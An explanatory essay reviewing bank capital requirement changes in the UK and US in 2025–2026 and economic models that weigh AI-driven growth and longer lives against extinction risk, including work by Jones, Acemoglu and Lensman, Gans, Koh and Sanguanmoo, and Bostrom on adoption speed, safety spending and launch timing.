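In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut its benchmark for the banking system's Tier 1 capital, the kind that best absorbs losses, from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The benchmark guides the capital requirements for individual banks. The Bank said the cut would support growth by giving banks more certainty and confidence to lend to households and businesses.

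The committee started from the same ideal ratio, 11 percent, in 2015 and 2025. In 2015 it added 2.5 points because official risk weights missed some dangers, and half a point for a buffer that banks can run down in a slump. In 2025 it added only 2 points, because better risk measurement was on the way, and counted the buffer within the 11 percent. The resulting cut, from 14 to 13 percent, did not rest on a finding that crises had become less harmful. The committee also pointed out that some large banks had become less important to the system.

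The Bank of England valued the benefits of today's capital requirements, compared with the capital banks had before the 2008 crisis, at about £15 billion of GDP a year. It estimated that growth is likely to be highest with requirements between 12 and 16 percent, including the 2-point allowance, so the new benchmark is near the bottom of the range. Some of the new evidence supported higher requirements, because capital may have become cheaper for banks and crises may do more lasting damage.

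A one-point cut in bank capital can justify only a little extra risk. If the Basel Committee was right that a point of capital costs 0.09 percent of output, and a crisis costs half a year's GDP, then by a rough calculation the cut pays only if it raises the yearly chance of a crisis by less than about 0.2 percentage points. If a crisis costs 158 percent of GDP, the limit is about 0.06 points.

In October 2026 HM Treasury urged the committee to go further. In its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), it asked for more proposals, particularly on overlapping requirements for domestic lending, and stressed that British rules must be internationally competitive. A month later the committee finished its review and kept the 13 percent benchmark. Regulators will consult on lower requirements for domestic lending, which would bring the system into line with the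 benchmark. But Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports the committee's warning that "reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability."

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day, warned of a growing risk that several financial weaknesses would cause damage at the same time, partly because of the complex borrowing that pays for AI investment. This warning is consistent with the committee's benchmark, because the committee sets the benchmark for normal conditions and can raise the buffer when dangers increase. But this approach depends on the committee noticing the danger early enough, as a higher buffer normally takes a year to come into force.

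### The American proposals of 2026

American regulators proposed stricter bank capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis and again in a later plan that they never completed. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports that critics of the later plan said it would make loans more expensive and weaken American banks against foreign rivals, while supporters called it crucial for stability. In March 2026, the regulators proposed loosening the rules instead.

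Federal Reserve staff estimated the effects in a memo to the Fed's board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026). They expected capital requirements to fall by 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for the next group, and 7.8 percent for banks with less than $100 billion in assets. The figures for the two larger groups include changes to the Fed's stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a severe recession. The percentages are relative to existing requirements, so a 10 percent requirement would fall to between 9.2 and 9.5 percent.

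The main benefit the staff cited was more bank lending, including mortgage lending, some of which had moved to less regulated lenders. They expected this lending to bring "significant economic benefits". They acknowledged that the changes could make the two smaller groups of banks less resilient, but did not expect a material loss of resilience, because American banks are strong and hold plenty of capital.

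Bringing loans back to banks could make the system safer if regulators can watch the risks more closely there. Keeping the loans outside banks does not fully protect the banks, because they supply much of the money that other financial firms borrow, as the Bank of England notes. The staff's argument that the risk is small because banks are now strong is less convincing. Large American banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, partly because regulators required it. If they respond to looser rules by holding less capital, they will lose some of that strength.

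The Fed approved the stress-test changes in September by 6 votes to 1 and will now average each bank's results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected the board to approve the capital rules for larger banks by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

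## Advanced AI as a single decision: how much extinction risk growth could justify

Jones treats advanced AI as a single decision because, if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. A bank regulator who sets capital requirements too low, by contrast, can raise them after the next crisis. In Jones's models, a planner who adds up everybody's welfare weighs a risk of extinction against economic growth of 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that Americans have averaged for 150 years. He doesn't claim to know the right stopping threshold, but he uses the models to show what it depends on.

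### Running AI for a limited time

In the simplest model, the planner decides how many years to run AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. When the planner switches AI off, both the growth and the risk stop.

One more year of AI makes everyone 10 percent richer for good, but it also gives them a 1 percent chance of losing all their remaining years. Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so that chance is as bad as a permanent 6 percent cut in consumption. Running AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, however, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop when

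value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = yearly growth ÷ yearly extinction risk.

The right side is 10, so AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility (a gamma of 1), this ratio rises from 6 to 10 only once consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. By then, the chance that AI has killed everyone is one in three.

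If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never start. The cutoff is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can measure the real risk accurately enough to tell 1 percent from 2.

With a higher gamma, the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer. At a yearly risk of 1 percent and a gamma of 2, the planner should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk has reached about 4 percent. With a gamma of 3, the planner should stop after 2.4 years, when the total risk is about 2 percent.

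Faster growth always raises the yearly risk at which AI is worth starting. At 20 percent growth, that threshold doubles to 3.3 percent, whatever gamma is. The total risk that the planner should accept before stopping rises from 33 to 50 percent with logarithmic utility, but only from 4.4 to 5.3 percent with a gamma of 2.

The threshold also depends on how rich people already are. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 0.8 percent. Both would face the same risk, so no single threshold suits them.

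### A one-time gamble

Jones's second model is closer to the one-off rule. The planner either adopts AI for good or never does, and the whole extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption keeps growing at 2 percent a year. For a gamma above 1, with today's consumption set to 1, the future is worth

U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

per person alive today. Here ū is the most utility anyone can get from a year of life, g is the growth rate, and r is how fast the weight on later years falls. Jones calculates r as the discount rate, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate, which comes to 2 percent. The stopping threshold is again 1 − U0/U1, where U0 is the value of the future without AI and U1 is its value with AI. Jones's 2023 working paper gives these thresholds:

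| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The second column is for a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. With a gamma of 2 or 3, the singularity hardly raises the threshold, because utility has a ceiling and people would get close to it without one. With a gamma of 2, the ceiling is 7 and today's utility is 6. The future is worth 325 without AI, 342 with 10 percent growth and 350 with infinite consumption. Ordinary growth provides 93 percent of the maximum, so a planner who accepts more than a 7.1 percent risk of extinction loses on average, however much AI raises consumption. Jones told Stanford GSB (2024), his business school's magazine, that 10 percent growth would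 be as good as a singularity, since "We're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates."

A gamma of 1.01 puts the ceiling on utility at 106, far above today's 6, so infinite consumption is a huge improvement on 10 percent growth. With a gamma of 1 or less there is no ceiling, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that such a formula describes what people want when the stakes are this high.

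The low thresholds depend on the ceiling staying fixed. The economist Philip Trammell has objected that new products may raise it. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could buy antibiotics. If AI made consumption infinite and also raised the ceiling by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the threshold at a gamma of 2 would rise from 7.1 to about 16 percent. We have little idea how far inventions could raise the ceiling, and we can't work it out from Jones's formula, because he fits it to how people value their lives now.

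### Longer lives

An AI that speeds up growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. In the last two columns of the table, it cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a gamma of 2 or 3, this raises the thresholds far more than infinite consumption does.

This is because the ceiling limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. Take someone who discounts her own future by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. Her remaining life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at full weight. If her annual chance of dying falls to 0.5 percent, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. She should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, for that improvement, even if she gets no richer. Bostrom gets still higher thresholds by assuming much longer lives.

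That argument works for a person alive now. It is weaker for a planner who also counts later generations, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed when the death rate falls, so the population grows faster. If the birth rate fell by the same amount, r would stay at 2 percent and the threshold at a gamma of 2 would return to 4.9 percent. As many people would be alive each year as if the death rate had not fallen, and the formula adds no value for the same people living longer. Jones argues that faster population growth isn't essential, citing an example where the number of births is constant and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's life then justifies a 50 percent risk, but it also doubles the population.

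Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that reproduction can make up for individual deaths, partly or fully depending on what people care about, but cannot make up for extinction. The more someone cares about humanity continuing, rather than about which particular people are alive, the less a lower death rate can justify a risk of extinction.

### Later generations and the published version

Giving more weight to the future lowers the threshold if AI only raises consumption. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the threshold for infinite consumption at a gamma of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the threshold from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would also benefit from longer lives.

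The 91 percent threshold is not a sensible guide to policy. With the lower discount rate, r is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. The future with AI therefore counts for about 11 times as much as the future without it, mostly because an ever-growing population almost cancels the discounting. A slightly lower discount rate would make the value of the future with AI infinite and the threshold 100 percent.

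This result seems to be absent from the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In slides for a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarizes the published finding that halving the death rate justifies a risk of about 25 percent, even if society doesn't discount later generations at all. The later model separates the rate at which people discount their own futures from the rate at which society discounts later generations. Only the first affects how much a person gains from living longer, so the justified risk stays near the 25 percent calculated above.

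The 33 percent threshold for logarithmic utility also stayed the same, but the threshold for growth alone fell. In the slides it is 2 percent or less for a gamma of 2 or 3, compared with 4.9 percent in the working paper for a gamma of 2. It probably fell because the published model gives more weight to generations who would be rich even without AI. This widens the main contrast between AI that only makes people richer and AI that also keeps them alive.

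### What the planner leaves out

Jones sets the value of extinction at zero, so in his model a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as a tenth of humanity dying for certain. If the loss from extinction were twice as large, with extinction worth −325 and a future without AI worth 325, the extinction risk that 10 percent growth could justify would fall from 4.9 to 2.5 percent at a gamma of 2. If the death rate were also halved, the threshold would fall from 29 to 17 percent.

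*The Economics of p(doom)* warns that in this kind of formula, a single number, gamma, determines how prudent people are about extinction, how patient they are and how much they dislike inequality between generations. Someone might reasonably want a high value for one of these and a low value for another.

Tom Houlden (2024) tested two more assumptions in a post for effective altruists, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*. The first, from Jones's simplest model, is that the economy stops growing when the planner switches AI off. Houlden let it keep growing by 2 percent a year. In a case close to logarithmic utility, this cut the optimal length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from 31 percent to 14 percent. In another case, AI was no longer worth starting.

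Ordinary growth also lowers the acceptable risk substantially when gamma is 2. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a future of ordinary growth is worth 325, so a 1 percent risk of extinction reduces that value by 3.25 in expectation. A year of 10 percent growth instead of 2 percent adds only 2. AI is worth starting only if the yearly risk is below about 0.6 percent, compared with 1.7 percent without another source of growth.

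The second assumption is that the planner can do nothing to make AI safer. Houlden considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, for an AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause helped only if utility curved gently and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. Otherwise, the loss from delay was larger than the gain in safety. At best, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent.

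That conclusion seems too unfavorable to pausing. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting, and originally found that many planners shouldn't pause at all. In August 2025 he reported an error in this calculation. The code had returned pause lengths that were better than similar lengths but not the best overall. The corrected code recommends pausing in more cases.

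A direct calculation for the six-month pause also favors waiting. With a gamma of 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and a fall in the yearly risk to 0.9 percent, the future is worth 328.9 without the pause and 329.6 with it. The gain is small, but waiting also loses little, because AI adds only about 4 to a future already worth 325. This calculation assumes that safety improves during the pause, which Houlden doubts will happen unless somebody pays for the research. It also leaves out what a planner might learn about the danger by waiting, which is central to Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model.

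### Spending to lower the risk

Jones (2025) asks how much safety would be worth if AI is coming anyway. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If that risk will arrive within two decades, people should be willing to pay about 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3 percent.

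None of this depends on later generations. Larger benefits from AI would increase the amount, because once AI is certain to arrive, a catastrophe would destroy those benefits too.

But money may not remove the whole risk. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and half of it is unavoidable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total to 0.75 percent. He calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent, although in a third of them the best amount is zero. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones advises spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

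The 15.8 percent figure is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending at that rate for ten years would total about $134,000 per person and, by his formula, lower the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model appears to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year. When the full cost is included, the first dollar spent in this example returns about 42 cents in benefits, so the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably too high as well.

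After this correction, the case for spending remains but depends much more on the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, with everything else unchanged, the corrected answer is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

Jones (2026) also makes a more modest proposal in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, saying it is easy to justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, or a third of 1 percent of US GDP. That is about $300 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. AI safety gets so little money now that the first $100 billion could well achieve this, though nobody has shown that it would.

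AI companies have little reason to spend that much on their own, because most of the people they put at risk are outsiders. Jones told Gilson that each company can also argue that its rivals will race ahead whatever it does, so it may as well continue. The planner in his model has no rivals and counts everyone's death equally, so the thresholds show what would be best for everyone rather than what a company would choose.

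### When people do not share the gains

The planner also gives everyone the same consumption. In practice, AI might make its owners enormously rich while other people lose their jobs. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, examines whether those who lose out would block AI even if it made society richer overall. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's instructions.

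The paper models a typical household that represents everyone who doesn't own private AI companies. Together, these people receive 70 percent of all consumption. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a singularity that raises total consumption by half. If a singularity happens, there is a 70 percent chance that it goes well for the household, whose share then rises to 100 percent, so it consumes 2.1 times as much as before. If it goes badly, the household's share falls by half, which leaves it with 75 percent of its old consumption because the total is 1.5 times as large. The household can veto AI, but doing so permanently reduces its consumption by 1 percent.

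Society gains in both cases and the household gains on average, but with a gamma of 10 the household vetoes AI, because a 30 percent chance of losing a quarter of its consumption outweighs the likely gain. If the household could insure itself by buying shares in the private AI companies, it could end up 50 percent richer in either case, and it would let AI go ahead. But many of those shares aren't for sale, and some of the companies don't exist yet.

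One part of the model is wrong because the agents gave extinction a utility of zero but left out the constant that makes life better than death. Every level of consumption therefore has negative utility, and extinction looks like an improvement. In the preface, Chen acknowledges that the veto result is incorrect as written, but says it holds if extinction is excluded.

Even then, the result depends on a very high gamma. If the example leaves out extinction and the cost of the veto, a household with a gamma below about 5 would accept AI. With a gamma of 2, it would refuse only if the bad outcome cut its consumption by more than about 55 percent. People who live on their wages could suffer a loss that severe if AI took over most work.

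A larger total gain doesn't raise the stopping threshold of people who expect to receive none of it, but sharing the gain with them can. In another of the paper's examples, AI multiplies total consumption by ten but halves the household's own consumption. If the government taxes the AI owners' consumption at 30 percent, the household ends up with 3.5 times what it had before, even after more than a quarter of the revenue is wasted. The household has to believe in advance that the government will collect the tax, because once the owners are that rich, it may be too late to use the veto.

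## Adopting AI while learning about its harms

Jones's planner knows the risk of extinction from the start and learns nothing more about it. In practice, people may gradually find out how dangerous AI is, and they can adopt it in some industries before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast they should adopt it, and finds that it can be right to adopt a technology more slowly if it is improving faster.

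### A model with many sectors

The economy has many sectors, such as education and banking, and each can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. Nobody knows at first whether this will happen. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, so each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe.

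After a disaster, the new technology does damage every year in each sector that uses it, in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. The planner would like those sectors to switch back, but some can't. Schools, for instance, may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

The planner cares only about average results. Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology when

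α × QN − QO > μ × λ × η × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α) × QN/(ρ − gN)].

The symbols have the following meanings. The values are made up for illustration and don't come from the paper:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| QO, QN | Quality of the old and new technologies | 1 and 1.5 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of QN | 2 |
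| ρ | Discount rate | 5% |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth in the quality of each technology | 2% and 3% |
| λ × η | Yearly arrival rate of a disaster, if one is coming, times the chance that the sector can't switch back | 0.05 |
| μ | Believed chance that a disaster is coming | to be found |

The left side of the condition is the extra output from using the new technology this year, which is 0.5 in the example. The right side is the chance that a disaster traps the sector this year, multiplied by the total loss if it does.

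That loss has two parts. The sector gives up the output of the old technology, which has a present value of 1/0.03, or about 33. The sector also produces 1.5 a year while doing damage of 3, and this net harm of 1.5 grows by 3 percent a year, so its present value is 1.5/0.02, or 75. The total is about 108, and the sector should adopt when 0.5 is more than μ × 0.05 × 108. The planner should wait if she thinks the chance of a disaster is above about 9.2 percent.

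If the new technology grows by 4 percent a year instead, the net harm has a present value of 150 and the threshold falls to about 5.5 percent.

### Why faster growth can justify waiting

The option value of delay applies here too, because faster growth makes a future disaster worse without increasing what the sector loses by waiting a year. That loss is still 0.5, since the technology keeps improving in the meantime and the sector can adopt the better version later. If no disaster comes, the new technology's output has a present value of 75 at 3 percent growth and 150 at 4 percent, so 0.5 is a smaller share of the total at the higher rate.

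A larger advantage today, by contrast, raises the threshold. If the new technology's quality is already 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold at 3 percent growth goes from 9.2 to 15 percent, even though a disaster would do more damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that adoption falls to zero as the new technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate. The benefits without a disaster are then almost infinite, and a delay hardly reduces them, while a disaster would be almost infinitely bad. The model doesn't work if growth exceeds the discount rate, because the future would then have infinite value. Applying it to Jones's 10 percent growth would therefore require a discount rate above 10 percent.

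In their numerical example, the economists use a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 2 percent for the old technology. They start with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because it also covers lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

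Some of that delay has nothing to do with danger. The two technologies start out equally good, so there is little reason to switch at first. By the economists' formula, the safest sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18. Adoption of the faster-growing technology falls behind after about 22 years, when the remaining sectors are more dangerous and the growing damage matters more.

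### Where the result fails

The result depends on how damage grows. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in the paper's *Online Appendix* that if damage stays fixed while the technology improves, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The same is true if damage grows but remains smaller than the sector's output, so that even a damaged sector produces something on balance. The first example gives these thresholds under each assumption:

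| Growth of the new technology | Damage is twice output | Damage is 90% of output | Damage is fixed at 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.2% | 39% | 29% |
| 4% | 5.5% | 45% | 36% |
| 4.5% | 3.0% | 49% | 40% |
| 4.9% | 0.7% | 52% | 43% |

The economists argue that many of AI's dangers grow with its abilities. An AI that writes better, for example, can also produce more convincing disinformation. That seems right, but the result also requires that the damage exceed everything the sector produces and that nobody be able to stop it. If people could close a trapped sector, they would lose only the old technology's output, worth 33, and the threshold would be 30 percent at any growth rate.

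The threshold also depends on sectors staying trapped forever. If they could escape after 30 years, it would be about 19 percent at 3 percent growth and still 16 percent at 4.9 percent growth. Most of the effect comes from damage in the distant future, which is hard to predict.

Another assumption is that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. If it improved only through use, waiting would postpone all the later growth as well. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, the loss from a year's delay would then be about 2.75 at 3 percent growth and 6.5 at 4 percent, instead of 0.5 in both cases. Faster growth could again be a reason to hurry. AI companies learn from their customers, but they also improve their models in ways that don't depend on schools or banks using them.

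The argument is therefore strongest for a technology that will keep improving anyway and could do growing harm that nobody can stop. Some of the worst fears about AI fit that description, but many of the more ordinary fears don't.

### Why firms adopt too fast

A firm that suffers only part of the damage has less reason to wait. If the firm in the first example bears half the damage and growth is 3 percent, it will adopt if it thinks the chance of a disaster is below 30 percent, although the threshold for society is 9.2 percent.

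Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so one of the most dangerous uses might come early. A tax on using AI can correct this if the government sets a different rate for each sector. A single rate slows adoption everywhere but can't change which firms go first. As an alternative, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors choose whether to adopt AI, while banning it in high-risk sectors until it looks safe enough. The government would still need a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous.

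Firms sometimes have their own reasons to wait. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, shows that fast progress can lead a firm to delay full deployment even when AI is harmless, because a system installed today may soon be obsolete. But the firm is waiting to protect its money, not the public, so the delay won't necessarily slow the most dangerous uses.

### When people learn by using the technology

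In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger simply by waiting. A 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, objects that selective early use may help people learn. It adds that a regulator could make AI riskier by pushing development into forms that are harder to monitor.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models AI adoption over two periods, assuming that people learn about harm only by using AI. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so a planner can be certain of learning whether AI is harmful only by adopting it everywhere.

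Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full adoption brings b − μd on average in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps the benefit if AI is safe and abandons it otherwise. With D as the weight on the second period, adoption is worthwhile if

b − μd + D × (1 − μ) × b > 0, or μ < (1 + D)b/(d + Db).

This limit has a sign error in the January 2024 draft, but the version above follows from the payoff in the draft's proof. If b is 1, d is 4 and D is 0.9, the planner should adopt if the chance of harm is below 39 percent. Without learning, the limit would be 25 percent. If the chance is between 25 and 39 percent, she expects to lose in the first period but adopts anyway to find out whether AI is safe.

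When adoption is irreversible, learning can push the planner either way. On the same figures, the best share of the economy to adopt AI in the first period is:

| Believed chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by use, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| 28% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At 20 percent, the planner would adopt AI everywhere if she couldn't learn about its harms, but she holds some sectors back because she may get bad news. At 28 percent, she would reject AI if she couldn't learn, but she tries it in part of the economy because she may get good news.

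A more powerful technology doesn't necessarily change these limits. In the reversible case, doubling both the benefit and the damage leaves the limit at 39 percent, while doubling only the benefit raises it to 66 percent.

Gans calls learning about a technology without adopting it "lab learning" and thinks it works best for things like drugs, which behave in a trial much as they do in ordinary use. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A test might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but do damage later.

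This is a good argument for trying AI in classrooms, but a weak one for trying something that might kill everyone. Using it would reveal that danger in time only if warning signs came before the catastrophe. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

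*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar compromise. A regulator would either release an AI system immediately or test it in a restricted setting first. After a test, the regulator would release the system or withdraw it.

### Speed limits

People probably learn about AI both by waiting and by using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm or gains more from success than society does. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm will learn or what it wants.

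The regulator's best policy in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. She limits the firm to the pace at which she would expand the technology herself, given what she expects to learn, and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. In the irreversible example with a 20 percent chance of harm, she would let AI spread to 69 percent of the economy in the first period. She would then allow full adoption if no harm had appeared, and no further expansion if it had.

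The firm can always go slower than the regulator allows. Doing so is probably good for everyone, because a firm that is more willing than society to take risks must have a strong reason to hold back. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't and goes as fast as she allows, she still gets the result she would have chosen herself.

The other advantage is that the regulator will want to keep the policy. This matters because a firm that expects her to change a rule later may speed up or slow down to influence her. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best worst-case guarantee and leaves her no reason to abandon it. The same approach works if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

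The proof doesn't show how high the limit should be. To set it, the regulator needs to know how she will learn, though not how the firm learns. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument supports a low limit if she learns mostly by waiting and damage grows with the technology, while Gans's argument supports a high one if she learns mostly from use that she can reverse.

The same assumption affects how reassuring the past few years should be. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this now looks premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a lot from them. But if disasters arrive at the rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, three years without one should lower a 20 percent belief that AI is seriously dangerous only to about 18 percent. If widespread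 use over those years had a 50 percent chance of exposing any serious danger, the belief should fall to 11 percent. Even then, the evidence would mostly concern the systems people had already used, and the next ones will be more powerful.

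## When to launch superintelligence: the cost of delay in lives

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year's delay means losing a year of extra output. Bostrom counts deaths instead. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure or prevent most of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks how much risk of extinction people alive today should accept for that, and how long they should wait while researchers reduce the risk.

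### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, for good. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch would otherwise kill everyone, with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

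(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent.

In the general formula, m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. Launching beats never launching when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

This is the one-off rule with utility measured in quality-adjusted life years. As in Jones's model, the threshold is high mainly because people would live longer. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life also became twice as good, and to 93 percent if ten times as good.

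### How long to wait

The 97 percent figure applies only if waiting achieves nothing. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at a rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. Let p be the current risk and r the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year). Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

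r × p > m0 × (1 − p) − m1.

The left side is the risk that waiting removes. The right side is the chance that someone dies during the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have saved them, with a small deduction for the extra time they live before the launch. Rearranging gives a threshold for launching now:

p < (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Suppose that the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Waiting removes risk at about 5 percentage points a year and loses only about 1.2, so people should wait. After 9.4 years the risk is 19 percent, the two sides are equal, and it is time to launch. The delays below are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formula:

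| Yearly fall in risk | Launch now if risk is below | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If progress is very slow, more people die during the wait than the extra safety would save. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that there is little to gain from waiting longer. The longest delays are justified between these extremes, when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

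Fast progress in safety research shortens the wait but makes an immediate launch much harder to justify. If researchers can halve the risk each year, launching today makes sense only if the risk is below 3.4 percent, even for someone who would accept a 97 percent risk if the alternative were never launching. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

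The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most real deaths come in old age. About 0.75 percent of the population, or 62 million people, actually die each year. Using that rate in the formula lowers the threshold for immediate launch from 19 to 6 percent if risk falls by 10 percent a year, and from 3.4 to 1 percent if it halves each year. Short delays are therefore easier to justify than Bostrom's tables imply. The case for very long delays changes less, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

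The best launch date also varies from person to person. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another 5 years should want a launch at any risk below 65 percent, while someone who expects to live another 60 should wait until it is below 13 percent. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

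### Why a larger prize has a limited effect

Bostrom then allows for life after superintelligence to be better as well as longer, and discounts later years at 3 percent. With risk falling by 10 percent a year, his formulas give these results:

| Quality of life after launch | Now or never: launch if risk is below | Now or later: launch now if risk is below | Best delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
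| Same as today | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 94% | 32% | 4.1 years |
| Infinitely good | 100% | 34% | 3.6 years |

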